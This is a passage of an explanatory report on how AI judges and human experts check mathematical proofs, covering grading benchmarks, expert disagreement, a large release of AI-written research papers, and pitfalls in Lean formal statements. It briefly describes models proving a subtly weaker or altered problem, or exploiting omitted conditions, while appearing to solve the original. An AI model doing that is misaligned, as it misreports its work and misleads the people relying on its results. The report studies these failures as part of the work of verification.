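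The errors that the automated judges missed were often arguments that proved only part of what was claimed. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two polynomials were equal at a single point and concluded that their coefficients matched. That doesn't follow, since $x$ and $x^2$ are both 1 when $x = 1$ but are different polynomials. The annotators caught the error, but ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted the step. It also accepted a proof by cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 had left out a case.

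Even GPT-5 was much better at recognizing that a solution was flawed than at locating the error. Its balanced accuracy was 70.6% when asked directly for the first wrong step, and 76.7% when it labeled every step and the researchers took the first one it marked incorrect. Longer reasoning also helped, raising gpt-oss-120b's balanced F1 from 61 at its lowest reasoning setting to 75 at its highest. Majority votes over up to sixteen quick readings by the smaller gpt-oss-20b barely improved its labels, so quick readings probably miss many of the same errors.

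In October 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested newer models on the same solutions while evaluating the verifier they had trained on Lean's labels. They also used IMO-GradingBench, which has 1,000 proofs of 30 olympiad problems. Humans graded each proof on a four-level scale, and the researchers counted only proofs with the top grade as valid. Both columns give balanced accuracy on whole solutions.

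| Model | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5% | 83.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0% | 81.8% |

All four scores on Hard2Verify are below the 89.7% that GPT-5 achieved a year earlier. The two teams used different instructions, and chance alone can move a score on 200 solutions by several points, so the lower scores don't mean that models have become worse at checking proofs. But if the newer models had nearly solved the task, they should have scored higher despite those differences.

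A balanced accuracy of 85% also means that many of the proofs a model accepts are invalid. About 30% of the IMO-GradingBench proofs have the top grade. A judge that is right on 85% of valid proofs and 85% of invalid ones would accept about 36 of every 100 proofs, and 10 or 11 of those would be invalid. Some of these would contain only a small slip, because the scoring counts every proof below the top grade as invalid.

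### A second expert's eye

*The Open Proof Corpus* compares models with individual experts who had much less time. Thirteen judges graded 5,062 proofs in four weeks. All had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. They marked each proof as correct or incorrect and could consult an official solution where one existed.

Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. If each judge errs independently with probability $p$, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

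$$(1-p)^2 + p^2 = 0.904,$$

which gives a $p$ of about 5%. At that rate, more than 200 of the proofs that only one judge graded have the wrong label. If judges tend to overlook the same errors, the number is higher, because they would then agree on some wrong labels.

GPT-5 matched the human labels 90.8% of the time, about as often as a second judge did. So an individual expert working at this speed had no measurable advantage over the best model of 2025 on pass-or-fail verdicts for ordinary competition proofs. Cheaper models may have caught up too. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best inexpensive open-weight judges agree with pass-or-fail grades as well as frontier models do, at 1% to 10% of the cost.

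This seems to conflict with the USAMO study, where GPT-5 did much worse than the experts. The most likely reason is that the tasks differed. A grader can correctly judge that a proof fails and still be poor at deciding whether it deserves two points or five. The USAMO study also used good solutions in which people had planted subtle errors, while the errors in the corpus were the models' own, and many of those were probably easier to spot.

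When the judges disagreed, it was usually because one of them had overlooked an error. Similarly, Huang and colleagues' models found critical errors in proofs that human graders had passed. On olympiad proofs, then, the experts' advantage in finding errors depends largely on having hours per proof, several readers and an official solution. A single expert reading quickly has mostly lost that advantage.

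### University proofs under two standards

The gap was wider on university mathematics. For *QEDBENCH*, five models wrote proofs for 272 advanced undergraduate and early graduate problems from ten fields. Forty-eight experts graded the proofs from 0 to 1, each working only in fields where they had published. Where possible, two experts graded each problem independently, and a third resolved any disagreement. The grading took over 1,000 hours, or about 45 minutes per proof.

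Seven models graded the same proofs. A score of 0.9 or more counted as a pass. (The experts' and judges' pass rates imply the two approximate figures.)

| Grader | Proofs passed | Passed, of those the experts failed | Failed, of those the experts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

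DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was the closest to the experts', but only because its mistakes partly cancelled out. It passed two fifths of the proofs the experts had failed, and failed an eighth of those they had passed. GPT-5.2 Pro had the lowest false acceptance rate of the seven judges, but the experts had still failed about one in six of the proofs it passed.

This gap is probably shrinking, though unevenly. On VerifierBench's harder selection of proofs in July 2026, GPT-5.5 accepted 27% of the invalid ones, but Claude Opus 4.8 still accepted 62%.

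The judges' leniency varied by field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 higher than the experts on average, and Qwen 2.5 Max 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts. *QEDBENCH* attributes these lower scores to the models penalising unstated steps in standard contour integral calculations, which experts accept. A single correction for leniency would therefore improve the grades in combinatorics but make them worse in complex analysis.

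Each problem had two sets of grading rules, which differed in how much a proof had to spell out. A model drafted both sets, and the experts revised them. Under the specialist's standard, a proof may leave out whatever would be trivial to an expert in the field. Under the course standard, students should argue from textbook definitions, and they lose marks for using advanced results without deriving them. For example, someone who evaluates an integral by citing the residue theorem has given a complete proof by the specialist's standard, but might lose most of the marks in a course that hasn't reached that theorem.

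GPT-5.2 Pro's scores hardly depended on which set of rules it used. Their correlation with the experts' scores was 0.69 under the specialist's rules and 0.67 under the course rules. The authors conclude that the model mostly applies its own standard of rigour, regardless of its instructions. That may be true, but the experts graded only by the specialist's rules, so there are no expert scores under the course rules for comparison. If few proofs depended on forbidden theorems, even a judge that followed the rules exactly would have given most proofs the same score under both sets.

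The experts didn't strictly follow the written standard either. They often took off 0.5 or 0.75 for a proof that used an advanced theorem to skip the main derivation, although they were supposed to apply the specialist's rules. These deductions may well have been sensible, but a verifier trained on such grades would learn the experts' habits along with the written rules.

### Mathematicians disagree about gaps

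Research on how mathematicians read proofs suggests that such differences are normal. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 active researchers whether an argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The researchers disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians accepted the argument more often than pure mathematicians did. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it, which makes sense if they had found a specific gap, since a reader who accepts a proof can only report having found none.

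However, Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found much more agreement. They showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians, who strongly agreed that the typical proofs were valid. The mathematicians split over two arguments, one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer. They regarded these as unusual and knew that colleagues might judge them differently. The two studies are compatible if mathematicians agree about most proofs and disagree about a borderline minority.

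*The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* reports interviews in which nine mathematicians read six arguments and evaluated the same argument differently depending on whether the researchers attributed it to a fellow mathematician or a student. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein asked mathematicians about qualities other than validity and found widespread disagreement about how precise, intricate and useful a single proof was.

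Such disagreement limits how often any verifier can match expert labels. Suppose 60% of experts would reject a borderline proof and 40% would accept it. Two experts picked at random agree on it only 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$). A verifier that always gives the majority's verdict matches a random expert's label 60% of the time, and no verifier can do better without knowing who wrote the label. Projects that send experts the proofs on which models disagree may be collecting many labels that other experts would dispute, although some of those proofs just contain an error that is hard to see.

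Written guidelines can remove some of the disagreement. The judges of *The Open Proof Corpus* had guidelines on which omissions a correct proof may contain. Four experienced judges tested them on about 300 proofs, grading around a third of the proofs twice, and the organisers then clarified the unclear cases. That may be why so few of the later disagreements were about standards. The thirteen judges' agreement therefore reflects the guidelines as well as their shared training.

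Graders can be accurate about rigour only once they have an agreed standard. Experts contribute by choosing a standard that suits the proof's readers and giving examples of how to apply it, not simply by being more accurate than models. By default, the models were stricter than the experts in some fields and more lenient in others, and changing GPT-5.2 Pro's instructions made little difference. Training on consistently graded examples may work better, but none of these studies tests that. Better mathematical ability alone wouldn't close the gap, because even a perfect understanding of a proof doesn't establish whether it is meant for a first-year student or a specialist.

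### Settling disputes

These projects handled disagreement in different ways. In the USAMO study, the two experts discussed their differences and agreed on a mark. In *QEDBENCH*, a third expert decided, and in *The Open Proof Corpus*, a coordinator reviewed the disputes. In *Hard2Verify*, several reviewers checked the solutions in turn. People made the final decisions in all four, and none of the studies compared those decisions with a model's, so they don't measure an expert advantage or show a trend.

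How much a model could help settle a dispute probably depends on what caused it. If one judge has overlooked an error, a model can point it out. *The Open Proof Corpus* used a model in a similar way. After the first several hundred proofs, its judges saw a summary by OpenAI's o4-mini that listed possible problems but gave no verdict. The judges reported that it helped them find errors faster and more accurately. The organisers checked whether the judges had started to copy the model, and found no significant change in how often their verdicts matched the model's.

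If both graders have seen the same gap but disagree about whether it matters, more checking won't settle the disagreement. A majority vote among models would only show which standard most of them apply. Someone has to decide what the grade is for, and then apply that decision to every similar proof.

*The Open Proof Corpus* probably contains about fifty proofs on which two judges disagreed. A cheap first test would be to give a model both judges' written reasons for each proof and ask it to resolve the disagreement. New experts would then review the model's decisions and the coordinator's without knowing which were which.

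## Checking research mathematics in 2026

Most of the experts in the grading studies had a correct solution to refer to. An open problem has no known solution, so a reader has to judge the proof on its own. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 papers on 372 open problems, produced by an internal AI model, that need to be checked this way.

### Four hundred papers without a formal proof

About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, and roughly 400 did not. If a referee needs two weeks for each paper, checking those 400 would take one person about fifteen years.

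Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the model had tried about 4,000 major open problems, so it failed on roughly nine in ten. That makes the unchecked papers harder to trust. If the model wrote a plausible but flawed proof for each of the other 3,600 or so problems, and a verifier wrongly accepted 1% of them, the release would contain 36 false solutions. At the 15% false acceptance rate of Kong and colleagues' finished verifier, it would contain about 540, which is more than the total number of problems in the release. A verifier with respectable test scores therefore isn't enough when most attempts fail. OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't easily judge how well it filtered the rest.

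The first errors came to light within a day of the release. OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code, on October 7 because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. One of the three papers concerned Weil classes on certain eight-dimensional spaces, a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

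It is unclear whether a person or a model first noticed the wrong sign. Whatever checks OpenAI made before the release missed it.

By October 10, another 14 papers had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. With the three withdrawals, that makes 17 of the 722 papers, or 2.4%. The true share is probably higher, because hardly anyone could have read more than a few of the papers in four days.

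Errors can also spread through the release, as the sign error did. One 62-page paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the release, so anyone checking it by hand has to check those papers too. If each of the three had an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole argument would have about an 86% chance of being right.

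### Which theorem did Lean check?

Lean largely solves this problem for the papers it covers, and a theorem that passes counts as proved. But a person still has to find out which theorem passed. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c, n \text{ with } n \ge 3, \quad a^n + b^n \neq c^n.$$

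The statement is false in Lean because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean would reject any attempted proof, and people would soon notice the mistake.

A slip that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. In any solution with positive numbers, $c$ must be larger than $b$, so someone might add the harmless assumption $b < c$. If they type $c < b$ by accident, the theorem becomes trivial, because $b^n$ alone is larger than $c^n$. Lean would correctly accept a proof a few lines long, but that proof would not establish Fermat's Last Theorem.

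How hard it is to spot such a slip depends on how much code the statement rests on. Mathlib, the shared library, has definitions that human experts have checked carefully. Anything beyond it needs a fresh reading:

| Statement | What a person has to read |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's theorem on the Riemann zeta function | Nine lines, using Mathlib's own definition of the function |
| The Hodge conjecture | Over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib |
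| Axiom Math's classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions, in a library written by AI |

The theorem in the first row limits where the zeta function can be zero, and therefore how far the number of primes below $x$ can differ from its predicted value. Leech and colleagues think a statement that short would be hard to rig, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the Lean check. Stating the Hodge conjecture takes so much code because Mathlib lacks some of the necessary definitions. Missing definitions may also be why the withdrawn papers had no Lean code, since at least one of them dealt with the same kind of question.

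The last row is the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are of whole numbers. The classification is a complete list of them, including 26 exceptions called sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib doesn't yet define. The mathematician who writes Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked Axiom's definitions of these groups. He considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

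That argument works well for ruling out a missing group. If Axiom had defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list. The claim that every finite simple group is on the list would then be false, and Lean could not have accepted a proof. But an entry that is too broad would not make the claim false. In the extreme case, a definition that accidentally covered every group would make the theorem trivially true. A mistake that big would have made the proof suspiciously short, and this one was very long, so the remaining worry is that the list includes a few extra groups. Only someone who reads the definitions can rule that out.

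Sometimes the Lean code doesn't attempt the main theorem. Xena found this for around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, or about 13%. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who hears that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that Lean had checked the conjecture.

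Someone also has to run the code, which can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Xena's writer to look at the resulting 13 million lines. He declined to vouch for anything until he could see the code compile, but his own computer ran out of memory. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on it.

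None of this requires a person to follow the proof. Someone who knows both Lean and the field has to read the statement and its definitions, but that takes far less time than refereeing 62 pages. Yet four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. By mid-November many of the papers still hadn't been through these tests, though Xena's writer had no reason to think that any would fail.

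Lean also doesn't check the argument in the accompanying paper. The theorem can be proved in Lean while the written argument is worthless, as with the bad √2 + √3 proof paired with code that squares the sum. Whether the written and formal arguments match matters most to people who want to learn from the paper or reuse its method.

### Proving a slightly different problem

A proof in ordinary language can also prove a different statement from the one intended, as with the slightly altered problems that QED's developers reported. Such a change is easy to overlook because every step of the proof may be correct.

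Suppose a model is asked to prove that for every whole number $n$ above 1, there is a prime between $n$ and $2n$, but it proves this only for all sufficiently large $n$. The weaker statement follows in a few lines from the prime number theorem, which describes roughly how many primes there are below a given number. A verifier that checks the proof line by line will find nothing wrong, especially if the model restates the problem in its own words at the top. The missing part is a finite check, but the proof doesn't establish how far the check has to go.

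One easy precaution would be to hide the proof. A checker, human or machine, would see only the original problem and the model's final theorem, and decide whether the second implies the first. In the example, the words "sufficiently large" would be hard to miss. For a research problem, this comparison can require an expert, because the usual wording of an open problem often leaves out conditions that everyone in the field takes for granted. A model can exploit such an omission to solve a version that nobody cares about.

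### Models review the published literature

Besides checking the work of models, mathematicians in 2026 used models to check human work, and the models found many errors that human reviewers had missed.

In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes a small trial in which he had AI check a few dozen published papers in areas he knows. It flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed all five himself. Some of the flags were counterexamples to the stated theorems. Another was in his own 2023 paper in *Semigroup Forum*, where the proof of Theorem 17 misdescribes part of a construction, although the theorem still seems to hold.

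Five out of five is a good result, but it is compatible with a true confirmation rate as low as 55%. He also already knew about the flaw in his own paper, because his co-author had pointed it out a few months earlier. The number theorist Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026) in *OpenAI, updated*, had a similar experience. A reader told him that the model Fable 5.1 had found an error in an example in one of his papers. Calegari called the complaint totally valid, but said people had already found the error.

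So experts missed these errors when the papers were written, and although some noticed them later, the corrections didn't reach most readers. Castillo-Ramirez thinks this is common and that many corrections exist only in the folklore of a field. He would like each paper to have a public record of the mistakes people have reported, confirmed and fixed. Machine review is therefore useful partly because it can make more readers aware of errors that a few specialists already know about.

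Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich describes a much larger search in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He and his colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post work without refereeing, and look for explicit counterexamples. Each counterexample was then verified and graded for severity.

| Worst problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
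|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Literal gap, but the intent is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

In nearly two thirds of the older papers, the model found a counterexample to a main theorem as written. Many of these errors are harmless, like forgetting to exclude zero from Fermat's Last Theorem. The last row is more worrying because 39 of the 656 papers had a central claim that doesn't hold up.

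Only two of the 137 papers in the later group had major errors. If the rate had stayed at 5.9%, a group that size would contain two or fewer about 1% of the time, so the apparent improvement is probably not just luck. But with a count this small, the new rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 5%.

Gehrunger thinks the most likely reason is that authors now run an AI check themselves and fix what it finds, which agrees with what colleagues have told him. He also mentions a more worrying possibility, that more of the recent papers are partly AI-written and a model may find it harder to spot errors in AI-written arguments. The two explanations have opposite implications for how far to trust the newer papers. Comparing recent papers whose authors disclosed AI use with those whose authors didn't would help, but the sample would need to be far larger, because the whole group contained two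 major errors. It is also unclear from his account how much of the verification people did, which matters a good deal for a count of errors.

The published proof of the classification runs to about 15,000 pages, and specialists had worked through it for decades. Axiom Math reported in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) that formalising the proof had exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. None of the errors made the theorem false, since Lean accepted the finished proof. A formal proof can't skip a step, so this method also finds gaps in arguments for true statements. The formalisation took dozens of AI agents 24 days.

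### What about the papers with no flag?

These reviews show that experts miss errors, but not how many errors the models missed. Castillo-Ramirez says he doesn't know what the AI overlooked in the papers where it found no errors.

A search for counterexamples cannot catch a broken proof of a true theorem, such as the one about √2 + √3, because no counterexample exists. Any paper with such a proof ends up in the "no counterexample" row.

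The number of missed errors depends on the share of errors that the search finds. The table gives this number for the 656 older papers, assuming all 39 major flags are right and no paper has more than one major error.

| Share of major errors found | Papers with a major error | Share of the other 617 papers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65 | 4% |
| 40% | about 98 | 9% |
| 20% | 195 | 25% |

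The top row uses GPT-5.4 mini's result on the corrected research papers in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*. GPT-6.1 Sol is a newer model, but it looked only for counterexamples to main theorems, so the share of flawed papers it caught could be higher or lower. Even at the top row's rate, it would have missed about two in five papers with a major error.

Settling this would require experts to read a random sample of the unflagged papers from scratch, as it would for DeepSeek's automatic labels. Checking a flag can take a few minutes, but Castillo-Ramirez estimates that certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. At two weeks each, thirty papers would take an expert more than a year. Even if all thirty were sound, the true error rate among unflagged papers could still be nearly 10%.

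This difference in effort probably explains why experts now mostly judge whether flagged flaws are real. Castillo-Ramirez suggests that journals run an AI check on each submission and ask referees to examine any concrete objection. That seems like a good use of referees, provided they don't assume a paper is correct because the check found no flaws.

### Checking a proof in self-contained pieces

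Corrected papers like those in the pseudo-formalization study can be used to estimate what a verifier misses with less new expert work, because their authors have already identified the errors. The estimate may be too favourable, since errors that nobody has noticed are probably harder to find than the ones that were corrected.

Pseudo-formalization checks a proof in small, self-contained pieces. As in Lean, each step must state explicitly what it uses from earlier in the proof. The pieces are written in ordinary language, so the method can be used even when Mathlib lacks definitions the proof needs.

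For the √2 + √3 proof, one piece would read roughly: "Let $x$ and $y$ be irrational. Then $x + y$ is irrational." A verifier that reads the whole proof may accept this sentence because the proof's conclusion is true. A verifier given only the general claim has good reason to try a few values, and $x = \sqrt2$, $y = -\sqrt2$ is a counterexample because the sum is 0.

The best evidence that checking the pieces helps comes from GPT-5.5. On the 16 AI-written research solutions, it found about 13 of the 24 errors without this step and 16 or 17 with it. The gain is promising but could easily shrink on a larger set. About seven errors were missed by every check, so an expert still needs to review solutions to research problems.

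Splitting a proof also risks hiding its mistakes, because the model that writes the pieces has to decide what each step means and may repair an error as it does so, as LeanSide's translator did with students' slips. Someone who knows the field could compare the pieces with the original text, which is easier than refereeing but still takes time.

### Judging a solution by whether it helps

In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son and colleagues (2026) evaluate solutions to research problems without reading the proofs for flaws. They reason that a correct solution should contain a method that works on similar problems. They give a model the candidate solution as an example, ask it easier, related questions whose answers are known, and score the candidate by how well the model does. This doesn't require a known solution to the original problem.

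The √2 + √3 proofs show how this could work. A related question might be whether $\sqrt2 + (3 - \sqrt2)$ is irrational. Both terms are irrational, so a model that copies the bad proof will answer yes, but the sum is 3. A model that copies the correct proof will square the sum, get 9, and find that the argument no longer applies because 9 is rational. Over many such questions, copying the correct proof should lead to more correct answers.

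The team tested this on research-level problems, each with one solution written by an expert and nine by models. With gpt-oss-120b, the top-ranked solution was correct 76.3% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the best conventional way of judging. This improvement is useful when someone has ten candidate solutions and time to read only one. But the top-ranked solution was still wrong in almost a quarter of cases, so the method can rank solutions but can't replace checking them.

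It also rewards a good method more than a correct proof. Suppose a solution squares √2 + √3 but writes $5 + \sqrt6$ where it should have $5 + 2\sqrt6$. A capable model will probably still get the arithmetic right on the related questions, so the flawed solution will score almost as well as a correct one. The same could happen with a sign error like the one in OpenAI's withdrawn paper. A solution to a subtly altered problem might also score well, because its method can be sound.

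Pseudo-formalization looks for local errors, so the two methods should complement each other fairly well. A sensible order would be to rank the candidates by usefulness, check the highest-ranked one piece by piece, and then ask an expert whether it answers the original question.

### Importance and understanding

Checking that the statement proved is the intended one and deciding whether a reported flaw is real both have right answers, and models will probably do more of both. It is harder to see how anyone would check a model's judgment of which results matter.

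Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's papers include solutions to 90 of the 500 top open problems in mathematics, but AI models ranked the problems. Individual results needed a specialist's opinion. For the zeta function theorem, they asked Calegari, who called it "a very strong intermediate result", of a kind nobody had expected to see without a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues also suggest that the ideas in the theorem's paper may not be very original, since it mostly makes two existing methods work together. Lean can't check how strong a result is or how original its ideas are.

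Practical value is also a poor guide. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) gives the example of a new algorithm for the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout signal processing. It improves on the classic running time by such a tiny power of a logarithm that it would save less than one part in a billion on a billion data points. He doesn't expect anyone to use it soon, but he thinks people who dwell on this misunderstand how mathematics progresses. He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 solutions could do new things with them, some practical.

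Aaronson sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, unless people are happy to leave the understanding and the applications to AI as well. The practical case for human understanding gets weaker if models can reuse one another's ideas without help. The remaining reason for it is that people want to know why things are true.

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, makes that second case in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but considers this close to an appeal to authority. Lean checks that every step is airtight, as a sceptic would, but its certificate convinces readers that a theorem is true without showing them why. A human sceptic comes to see why by doing the checking. Friedman's example, from the mathematician David Bessis, is the claim that a straight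 line meets a circle in at most two points. Anyone who tries to picture a third point soon becomes convinced that there can't be one, and also sees why.

Friedman's objection is about what mathematicians know, so it doesn't weaken the certificate as evidence. Someone who only wants to use the theorem can safely ignore the objection. But it does mean that a perfect verifier would leave a large part of the work undone.

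OpenAI seems to have accepted some of this. On October 26 it announced three more results, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* that this time the company had already handed the work to expert "shepherds" to complete. But there may not be enough specialists with the time to do the same for the 372 problems of October 6.
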